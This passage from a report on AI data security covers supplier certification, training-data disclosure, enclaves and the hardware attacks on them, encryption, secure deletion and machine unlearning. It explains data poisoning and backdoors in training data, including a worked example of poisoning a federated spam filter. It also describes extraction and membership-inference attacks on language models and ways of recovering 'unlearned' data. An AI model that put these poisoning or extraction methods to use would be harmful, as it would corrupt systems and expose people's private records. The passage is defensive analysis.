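Invalidating the certificates was harder than issuing them. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel pointed out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* published the company's email to registered customers, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon would revoke every certificate issued to date. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the forged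 images even then. Revocation only works on sites that check for it, and on those sites it presumably also casts doubt on genuine photographs from the same cameras.

Content credentials are still of some use to a dataset curator. If a manufacturer revokes its certificates, the curator can search for every image that carries one and review those first. To do this, the curator must have kept the credentials, which an ordinary resizing program may strip out with the rest of the metadata.

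### Data statements and missing metadata

A data statement describes a whole dataset. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the idea in 2018 for collections of text. They wanted curators to state why they chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts use, and who the speakers and annotators were. People who use the data later can then judge whether a model trained on it is likely to work for different people.

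The guidance lists "bad data statements", including missing metadata, among the risks of maliciously modified data, although its main reason doesn't involve an attacker. Data without context is easy to misread. For example, a column of body temperatures with no unit could mix Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model trained on it would learn false patterns. The guidance adds briefly that an attacker who modifies metadata also puts the system at risk.

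The danger is clearest when an organisation tries to recover from an attack. Suppose the X-ray company holds 10,000 scans and learns that intruders had broken into a supplier that provided 400 of them. The company searches for the supplier's name and deletes the scans it finds. If the intruders had blanked the source field on 50 of them, the search returns only 350, and the other 50 stay in the training set. A hash that covers only the images and labels would still match, because neither has changed.

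To prevent this, the company can include the metadata in each hash and refuse to train on any record without a source. NSA similarly asks companies to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training. It also suggests filling gaps from reference data or trusted third parties. This is riskier for provenance because a guessed source looks the same as a recorded one unless the company marks it as a guess.

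### What a supplier's certificate can establish

Most organisations can't trace outside data back to its origin themselves, so the agencies want suppliers to vouch for it. The guidance says data consumers should "strongly consider" requiring providers of datasets and models to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. It asks for a broader promise from curators, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it.

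A supplier can truthfully promise that a poisoned dataset contains no known compromised data, provided nobody has found the poison. The promise also gives suppliers a reason not to look, because a supplier who never searches can honestly sign it. A buyer should therefore ask which reports of compromised data the supplier checked, when it checked them and what else it did to look. The contract should also require the supplier to pass on later discoveries, since the certificate covers only what was known when it was signed.

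No curator of a web-scale dataset can really keep the broader promise. If a curator checks n randomly chosen records and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad records is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding nothing wrong in 3,000 records would therefore still allow for up to 0.1% of the dataset to be bad, or a million records in a dataset of a billion. To lower that limit to 1,000 records, the curator would have to check three million. Even then, the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise bad records, which a careful attacker will try to prevent.

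A certificate shows that a named organisation made a particular statement on a particular date. This may give the buyer a legal claim if the statement was false, and some suppliers will check more carefully before they sign. The buyer also learns something if a supplier refuses to sign.

For foundation models, the agencies concede that filtering out bad data is "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, they write, developers would attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. Evidence seems the most useful thing they request, because a buyer can examine it. For example, a developer could plant 1,000 known bad records in its data and report how many the filter caught. A real attacker's records might be harder to spot, but the buyer could at least question the developer about the result.

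NSA also advises organisations to track the data used to train the models in each model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it descends from. Suppose a contractor adapts model C, which a supplier made by fine-tuning model B. The supplier can honestly certify its own fine-tuning data even if it knows very little about B's training data. If researchers later find that B's training data was poisoned, the contractor needs the lineage to learn that its own system may be affected. A complete lineage would also include any model whose output was used as training data.

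### What model providers disclose

AI companies publicly disclose far too little about their training data for a buyer to check such a certificate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their practices. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

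The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers made the test stricter, and 55 of the 100 questions were new. But companies did disclose less in some cases, and only seven agreed to submit reports, compared with 14 the year before. The questions on data sources require only the top five of each kind, so a company could get full marks without naming most of its sources.

The European Union (EU) AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they should use. Later that year, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short descriptions, with far less detail than required. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training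 Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures under a similar Californian law were also broad.

The EU gained the power to enforce its rule on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 public summaries of training content, twice as many as in early August. It also lists 46 models for which the lab's researchers think a summary is missing. The researchers have graded 64 summaries so far, using a method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

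| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Pleias and other small developers of open models get good grades, but size and openness don't explain everything. IBM ranked first in the transparency index, yet the tracker lists several of its newer Granite models as having no summary. The researchers may have missed some summaries, since they complain that the documents are very hard to find.

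Some of the omissions matter for security. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that most developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. If someone discovers poisoned pages in one version, a buyer can't tell whether a model was trained on that version. No developer had listed the websites it crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain measure to filter illegal content, which doesn't commit it to using that measure.

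These grades measure disclosure, which the EU requires largely to benefit copyright holders. A developer could list every website it used, earn an A+ and still have trained on poisoned pages.

### "Know your supplier"

A buyer who cannot trace a dataset's history can at least investigate its supplier. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), written for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, argues for this approach, which borrows from the way banks must check who their customers are. The buyer would look into who owns the supplier and where it is incorporated, write security requirements into the contract and ask for independent audits.

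Sherman wants this to cover much more than training data. The paper lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights (the learned parameters), application programming interfaces, and software development kits. The last two are software that connects models to other systems, and Sherman concedes that they aren't strictly data. He intends the longer list to correct the narrow focus of policymakers in Washington, who first worried almost entirely about the quantity of training data and then moved on to model weights.

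Testing data shows why the wider view is useful. A poisoned model may pass its evaluation if an attacker has removed the test examples that would expose it. Sherman gives the example of a university website that hosts test sets for image recognition. The university's reputation offers little assurance if outsiders can upload anything, so a buyer should find out who made each dataset and who can add to it.

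Sherman argues that existing security practices deal with many of the risks to AI data. The main exceptions are poisoned training data and backdoors, where encryption, access controls and signatures do little if the data was bad at the source. For these cases, Sherman suggests asking suppliers to attest to their measures against poisoning and noting which suppliers never mention poisoning.

The approach works best for a supplier with a registered name and a contract, and much less well for a dataset assembled from millions of websites, whose owners no buyer could investigate. Ownership checks also miss poisoned pages that an honest supplier has scraped unknowingly. Sherman recognises part of this problem, naming opaque companies and unclear chains of custody as serious obstacles.

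### The AI bill of materials

Sherman also mentions asking suppliers for an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what went into an AI system. The May 2025 guidance doesn't use the term. By March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners were telling organisations to "require and maintain" one, or equivalent documentation. They also advised choosing models whose lists include training data sources and known limitations.

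For the contractor that fine-tunes a foundation model on 5,000 of its own documents, the list would contain the base model, the documents, the test set and the software libraries, each with a version, a supplier and a hash. When a warning arrives about a dataset or model, the contractor can search the list in seconds instead of asking staff. It has to update the list whenever it retrains the model or replaces a component.

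The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which lists the packages inside a program. A buyer can partly check that list, because a scanner can find many of the packages by inspecting the program's files. But nobody can recover a list of training datasets from a model's parameters, so the contractor has to copy it from the developer. For many of the best-known models, that list would contain only a few broad categories and an archive with no version number.

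The March 2026 guidance suggests that contracts include audit rights, which could let a buyer check what was not disclosed. A large government customer might get these rights from a foundation model developer. A small contractor probably won't, but it should at least write "not disclosed" in its own list, so that when a warning comes it knows which models it can't rule out.

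## Trusted infrastructure, access control and encryption

Hashes, signatures and ledgers can reveal that someone altered the company's X-rays, but they can't stop an intruder from altering or copying them. Controls 4 to 8 of the guidance are meant to prevent both, and they protect data in three states.

| State | Example | Who might get at the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Scans on a drive | A thief who takes the drive | AES-256 encryption in certified storage |
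| In transit | Scans on their way to a training server | An eavesdropper on the network | An encrypted connection (TLS) |
| During processing | Scans in the server's memory | An intruder or administrator on that server | A secure enclave |

Gaps in protection are easy to overlook when data moves from storage to use. An encrypted drive protects scans from a thief, but the server decrypts them when the training program reads them, and an intruder on the server can then copy them from memory.

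### Zero trust: one request for a training dataset

Many older networks check users mainly when they enter the network. An employee who logs in from the office can then reach most of the servers, and so can an intruder with the employee's password. Under zero trust, the system checks every request separately and doesn't trust any request just because it comes from inside the network. NSA recommends zero trust in a single sentence and refers readers to a 2020 NIST publication.

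Suppose an engineer at the X-ray company wants to retrain its diagnostic model on 10,000 scans.

1. The engineer submits a training job. A gateway in front of the storage server holds the request and sends its details to a policy engine, the program that makes the decision.
2. The policy engine confirms the engineer's identity with a hardware key and checks that the laptop and the training server have current security updates.
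3. It looks up the dataset's label, "patient data", and confirms that the engineer's project may use such data for training.
4. It issues a credential that lasts one hour and lets the job read these scans, but not change them or open anything else.
5. The gateway admits the job and logs the access. If the credential later appears on an unknown machine, the policy engine cancels it.

The read-only limit helps most against poisoning, because a thief with this credential could copy the scans for up to an hour but couldn't relabel them. An annotator whose job is to relabel scans could still poison the data by mislabeling them, as could anyone who takes over the annotator's account and device.

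During a three-week run, the training program has to renew a one-hour credential about 500 times, so it needs its own identity, which an intruder could also steal. The policy engine is an even better target, because whoever controls it can approve any request.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

In a secure enclave, the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that the operating system never receives. Current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine in this way (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others). Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI computation.

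A customer who rents such a machine also needs to know what software it runs, and can check this through remote attestation. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, then uses a key that the manufacturer vouches for to sign a report containing the hash. The X-ray company compares the hash with that of the training program it approved, and sends the key to decrypt the scans only if the two match. If someone at the cloud provider had changed one line of the program, the hash would differ and the scans would stay encrypted.

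This protection can slow a finished model only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard packages as shipped.

The GPU calculates as fast as before, so the extra time comes from communication. Each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection, and the test program sent about 180 of them per step. Sending them one by one made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded them once and replayed them as a single batch, the step took only 4% longer.

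Training has a higher overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange results, which they have to encrypt. With eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10–13%, and 24% in one run with 8-bit numbers. An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found that the average training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long, and that one language model, GPT-2-XL, slowed down by a factor of 41.6. Bundling many small messages into larger ones reduced that to 3.03.

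These studies used different software and models, so the gap doesn't measure hardware progress alone. Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures. An organisation should time its own workload before it sets a budget.

### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed

Enclaves are meant to protect data even from the company that runs the server, but researchers have repeatedly shown that they can fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that records the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so repeated patterns in the traffic leak information. The researchers used this leak to extract an attestation key from fully updated Intel machines. They could then forge attestation reports, and they passed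 NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work without protection.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and another from 2025, Battering RAM, to the same repetitive encryption, which only a hardware change can fix. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited a different gap, the encryption's lack of any check that data is current. Their device, built from $159 of parts, makes the memory discard new data, and the processor reads the old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they could make a backdoored machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

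Both devices require someone to open the server. Intel (2025) considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's design assumes that the customer distrusts the cloud's software administrators but trusts the hardware's operator not to tamper with it while it is running. The primer acknowledges that the administrators and the operator usually belong to the same company.

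Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets the software managing AMD's virtual machines read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another that extracts a root secret from an older AMD processor.

Attestation also shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could let a customer check a genuine server and then divert the customer's data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

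An enclave in a guarded data centre is still worth losing a few percent of throughput, because it adds a barrier against remote intruders and other customers on the same server. But an enclave is a poor reason to send patient scans to a host whose staff the company wouldn't trust with physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying a machine's location or accepting only listed processors in secure places. The guidance mentions none of these limits.

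### AES-256 and the keys it depends on

AES-256 is a cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same secret 256-bit key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many for an ordinary computer to try. The best known general quantum search, Grover's algorithm, would need about the square root of that number of steps:

√(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 10²² years. The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, so splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. Valsorda argues that even AES-128 is safe and that worrying about key length distracts from more urgent work. *Quantum Computing for Cybersecurity Professionals* points out that NSA's rules for national security systems require AES-256 and name nothing larger.

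RSA and elliptic curves are much weaker against a quantum computer because Shor's algorithm can quickly find a repeating pattern in their mathematics. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. For example, the powers of 7, when divided by 15, leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat. Half the length of that cycle is two, and 7² leaves the remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. An ordinary computer can't find the length of the cycle for a 600-digit number in any reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in AES.

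The difference matters because two computers with no shared secret usually use a public-key method to agree on an AES key. An eavesdropper who has recorded this exchange and the encrypted scans could later use a quantum computer to calculate the AES key, however strong AES-256 is.

The guidance confusingly recommends "TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption" for data in transit, as if these were alternatives. A connection needs both, AES-256 to encrypt the data and a quantum-resistant method to agree on the key. The agencies cite the right standard for key agreement, FIPS 203, which defines ML-KEM. One computer sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the first can decrypt. Both then derive the AES key from that secret. The largest version of ML-KEM adds about 3 kilobytes to a connection, which is negligible compared with the size of a dataset.

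Organisations that can't change key exchange and signatures at the same time should change key exchange first, at least for data that will stay sensitive for decades, because no later upgrade can protect traffic that someone has already recorded. The US timetable has the same order. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's final plan, and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the federal milestones as 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

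### FIPS 140-3 certificates, and the end of FIPS 140-2

A sound cipher can still fail if a program implements it badly, for instance by choosing predictable keys. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the software libraries or chips that carry out encryption. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues a certificate. Federal agencies have a strong reason to insist on a certificate, because data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plaintext under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020).

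The standard has four security levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection, while Level 3 hardware must resist tampering and erase its keys if someone opens it. The agencies overstate the protection when they write that compliance ensures "high-level security against advanced intrusion attempts". For example, the site of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists a valid certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic library, but only at Level 1, with physical security marked as not applicable. A buyer who wants a tamper-resistant drive needs to check the security level as well as the certificate.

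A certificate also covers only one version of a module in one configuration, not the product around it. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes a certified YubiKey, a small login device, that was weaker than the consumer model because of the self-tests the standard required.

The joint guidance cites an older standard, FIPS 140-2, for Level 3. Under NIST's timetable, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep using the certified modules in existing systems, and NIST supports buying more for those systems, but new systems need FIPS 140-3.

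Replacements are slow to arrive. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, counted 285 modules under review in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratory testing. It advises organisations whose new module is still in the queue to either adopt it early or keep using the historical one, and to record either choice as a risk.

The guidance recommends both quantum-resistant methods and validated modules, but validation delays make it hard to follow both recommendations at once. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered the quantum-resistant schemes ML-KEM (for key establishment) or ML-DSA (for signatures). OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added both in April 2025 but did not get its certificate until 19 months later. Organisations that must use validated modules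 may have to wait for their suppliers, while others can switch now.

### Classifying what a model produces

Encryption and access rules depend on labels, because a policy engine can't protect patient data that nobody has labelled as patient data. Under Control 5, organisations should therefore classify data by sensitivity, and an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, "rather than creating a separate set of guardrails". This is simpler than filtering secrets out of the output, which would require recognising every paraphrase of them.

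The guidance doesn't specify whether "input" includes the training data. Suppose the contractor's 5,000 fine-tuning documents include 4,000 public manuals, 950 internal reports and 50 secret ones. An employee asks the model for a truck's tyre pressure, which is in a public manual. If training data counts as input, the answer is classified as secret, and so is everything else the model writes, so employees without clearance can't use it. If only the question counts, the answer is classified as public, but so is any answer that repeats something from the secret reports.

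The first reading is safer, and the contractor should also store the model as a secret document. But if people see "secret" on every tyre pressure figure, they may stop taking the label seriously. A better design would leave the secret reports out of training. When an employee asks a question, the system searches only the documents that person may open and passes the relevant ones to the model. The answer then takes the highest label among those documents and the model's training data.

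Even this can set the label too low. A parts order, a port booking and a leave calendar may each be labeled internal, but an answer that combines them could reveal the date of a secret deployment, so a person still has to review answers that draw on many sources.

### Training without pooling the data

Organisations sometimes want to train a model together but can't show each other their records. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinator. In the simplest version, the coordinator averages them and sends the average back for another round:

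θ_new = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K

Here θ₁ to θ_K are the parameters from the K participants. Each participant keeps its records where they are but has to transmit its parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 100 rounds with ten participants would generate about 28 TB of traffic, counting both uploads and downloads.

The coordinator can't inspect data it never receives, which is a serious weakness if one participant's data is poisoned. Suppose three offices jointly train the spam filter from the earlier example, whose only parameter is its threshold. Two of them send 3.5. The third has the attacker's three messages in its data and sends 5.5. The average is 4.17, so spam with 4 links now gets through at all three offices. If the data had been in one place, a reviewer could have noticed three odd messages with 9 links each. The coordinator sees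 only 5.5, which an honest office would also send if its staff exchanged newsletters full of links. Taking the median instead of the average would give 3.5, but it would also discard a 5.5 from an honest office.

Parameters can also leak the records used to train them. If a model calculates wx + b and a participant trains it for one step on a single record x, the change in w is x times the change in b. Anyone who sees both changes can recover the record by dividing the change in w by the change in b.

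Secure multi-party computation can prevent this leak by letting several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. To add up their thresholds, the three offices first write them in tenths, as 35, 35 and 55. Each office splits its number into three random-looking shares that, ignoring the thousands, add up to that number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two offices.

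| | Office A holds | Office B holds | Office C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 35 | 412 | 260 | 363 |
| Shares of B's 35 | 907 | 18 | 110 |
| Shares of C's 55 | 141 | 633 | 281 |
| Column total without the thousands | 460 | 911 | 754 |

The offices publish only their column totals, which add up to 2,125, or 125 after dropping the thousands. This gives an average threshold of 4.17 without revealing any single office's contribution to the coordinator. The coordinator therefore can't see the unusual 5.5, which was its only clue.

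Adding hidden numbers takes little computation in this scheme, but multiplying two of them requires extra messages between the parties, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word. In 2023 a system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token, a word or part of a word, with a 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary GPU running the model without this protection takes a fraction of a second. Protected systems that run on GPUs are faster than PUMA but remain far slower than unprotected models.

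NSA recommends secure multi-party computation for both training and running models, with only a general warning about the computation required. In its table of life-cycle stages, it more realistically suggests the technique "when appropriate and possible". The technique often suits adding up the updates in federated learning, but rarely suits running a large language model.

Participants can use enclaves to restore some of the lost scrutiny. Each office could run an agreed inspection program on its own data inside an enclave and send the coordinator an attestation report with the result. The coordinator would learn whether the data passed without seeing the data itself. But the program would catch only the kinds of poisoning its developers had thought of, and a dishonest office could use its physical access to the server to tamper with the enclave.

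### Data that was bad on arrival

These controls keep outsiders from reading or altering data, but, like signatures, they don't detect data that was already bad when it arrived. If the spam filter's team accepts the attacker's three messages, the policy engine will release them to an authorised training job, and the enclave will correctly attest that the approved program is running. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, SEV-SNP "protects the execution environment, not the program running inside it", and the same limit applies to the data the program reads.

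## Secure deletion and what a trained model retains

When the X-ray company retires a server, its drives still hold patients' scans even if the files have been deleted, because an ordinary delete command only marks their space as free. Under Control 9 of the guidance, organisations should therefore erase working drives before reusing or retiring them. NSA names three methods (overwriting, block erase and cryptographic erase) and leaves the details to NIST.

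### Erasing a drive

Overwriting replaces the old data with zeros or random values. On a magnetic hard drive, the new values normally go to the same physical place as the old ones, so one pass is usually enough. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July draft for NIST, advises against this because it adds very little protection. Even one pass over a 20 TB drive takes about 22 hours at 250 MB per second, and it can miss sectors that the drive has retired as faulty.

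Solid-state drives use flash memory, which can't rewrite data in place. When software overwrites a scan, the drive puts the new values in a fresh block and may keep the old block for some time. The drive also has spare memory that software can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory where the user can address only 900 GB. Filling all 900 GB with zeros could leave up to 124 GB of old data behind.

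Block erase, which works only on flash storage, avoids this problem. The drive's controller electrically resets its flash blocks, including the spare ones, usually within minutes. But the owner has to trust the manufacturer to have implemented it correctly. In 2011, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found a drive that reported a successful erase but still held all its data.

Cryptographic erase works on both kinds of drive if the drive encrypted the data before storing it. The drive destroys its key in a fraction of a second, which makes the data unreadable. Customers of cloud storage may have no other option, because they can't reach the physical drives. The method fails if someone turned on encryption after storing the scans, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

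| Method | Magnetic drive | Solid-state drive | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Works, but slowly | Unreliable | Old data in spare or retired areas |
| Block erase | Not available | Works quickly | A faulty implementation |
| Cryptographic erase | Works if the drive encrypts | Works if the drive encrypts | Older unencrypted data, surviving keys |

NSA limits this advice to "functional" drives because a broken drive may not respond to commands, in which case the owner has to destroy it. Chandramouli and Hibbard would allow shredding only for the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive can hold so much. They also warn that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable.

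The guidance cites the 2014 revision of NIST's guidelines, which Chandramouli and Hibbard's final Revision 2 replaced on 26 September 2025, four months after the guidance came out. According to NIST's release notice, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the new revision concentrates on running a deletion programme across an organisation. It replaces the details of each technique, except cryptographic erase, with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883 (an industry standard), NSA's specifications or another approved standard. Anyone who needs help with a particular drive will therefore have to consult another document as well.

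### Extracting training text

Wiping the drives does not change a model the company has already trained on the scans. NSA warns that attackers can extract sensitive information from models indirectly, but its deletion advice covers only drives.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its parameters store the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text, which is how researchers usually measure memorisation. The field's standard requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches could be coincidences.

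Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. In response to these plain requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, counting only long, nearly exact passages. These results were unusually high. Although the researchers mainly chose books that another model had memorised heavily, most of their experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

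Some higher figures are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that it counted matches as short as five words and that its prompts contained plot summaries that could leak the text. For a book split into 300 excerpts, the method would pool matches from 30,000 outputs, together about 100 times the length of the book. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

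A famous novel appears in many places on the web, so it is a poor guide to how much a model would retain of the contractor's 5,000 internal documents. A closer comparison is *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), which fine-tuned models on about 5,000 question-and-answer records in mathematics and coding, then asked them for questions on various topics. Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1.90%. At the higher rate, a model would reproduce about 119 of the contractor's documents, although long reports are probably harder to reproduce than short questions. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since mathematics questions often resemble each other.

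When the researchers added 50 poisoned examples to the training data, the rates rose to 8.84% and 5.85%. An outsider who can contribute training data may therefore be able to steal other people's contributions. Filtering the incoming data offers little protection, because the best filter the researchers tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

### Model inversion and membership inference

An attacker can learn about training data without recovering any of it word for word. NCSC-NZ's copy of the March 2026 guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, lists two such attacks. Model inversion reveals general information about the data, and membership inference shows whether a particular record was in the training set.

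In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used inversion to reconstruct recognisable faces from a face recognition model. They started with an image and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the model's confidence that it showed a named person. The result resembled the person but didn't have to match any single training photograph.

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on lung cancer patients, anyone who learns that a patient's scan was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. Membership inference attacks work because models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their training data. In a strong version, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the scan and some without it. Suppose the average error on the scan is 0.2 for models trained with it and 0.6 for models trained without it. If the hospital's model has an error of 0.25,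 it was probably trained on the scan.

Researchers often score membership inference attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested attacks on language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attacks beat chance, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared records that the Pythia models had seen by a given training step with records they had not yet seen. None of the attacks it tested significantly beat chance on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

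These averages are reassuring for huge datasets that are used about once in training. They are less reassuring for the contractor, whose model may be trained on a small set several times, and a few unusual records can be easy to identify even when the average is reassuring. The attacks' weakness also leaves patients without a dependable way to check whether a company removed their data from a model.

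### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove a record's influence from a trained model without repeating all the training. This is easy for the earlier spam filter. With the attacker's three messages included, the six messages counted as legitimate had 30 links, an average of 5. Subtracting the attacker's 27 links leaves 3 links across three messages, so the average returns to 1 and the threshold to 3.5, exactly as if the team had never used the attacker's messages.

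Nobody can do the same subtraction on a large neural network. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous steps produced, so one record can affect every later step. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to increase the model's error on the unwanted record. But the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the record, and such a model wouldn't have an unusually high error on it. Gradient ascent can therefore damage the model without producing the one the company wants.

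Recent tests show that unlearning can be incomplete. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on two models, using direct and indirect questions about the target. On Qwen3-8B, one method cut the score for direct recall from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still answered 64.9% of the indirect questions correctly, down from 100%. Llama-3-8B answered only 35–40% of the indirect questions correctly, but its accuracy on control questions also fell from 100% to between 36.5% and 52%, which shows that it had lost much more than the target.

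Rephrasing a question can be enough to recover a supposedly forgotten fact. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Across four unlearning methods, adversarial questions still succeeded 72.8–84.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

Compression can also reverse unlearning. To save memory, operators often round a model's parameters to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding may turn both into 0.5, erasing the change. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that 4-bit rounding restored forgotten content even in models that had passed checks at higher precision. Rounding to 8 bits was harmless. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that reported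 recovery of up to 83% after 4-bit rounding.

Better methods may fix this weakness. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method whose score for verbatim recall of books was still only 0.87 after 4-bit rounding. On news articles, however, its score for remembered facts rose by 9.43 points to 28.8.

Several studies cited in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a little further training can also bring the knowledge back. To judge whether this reflects leftover knowledge or ordinary learning, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. If the unlearned model recovers the facts consistently faster than the reference model, it probably never lost them. But a company that has trained such a reference model could use it instead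 of the unlearned one.

Retraining from scratch without the record remains the exact way to remove its influence, because the record then plays no part in training. For a foundation model, this may take months and be very expensive. The contractor has a much easier task. It can remove the one document, return to the original foundation model and fine-tune again on the other 4,999. It also has to delete the old model and its backups, and check the remaining data for copies of the document.

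The X-ray company can limit retraining by planning ahead. If it splits its 10,000 scans into ten groups, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions, it has to retrain only one model to remove a scan. Each model is trained on fewer scans, however, so accuracy may suffer.

### Masking data before training

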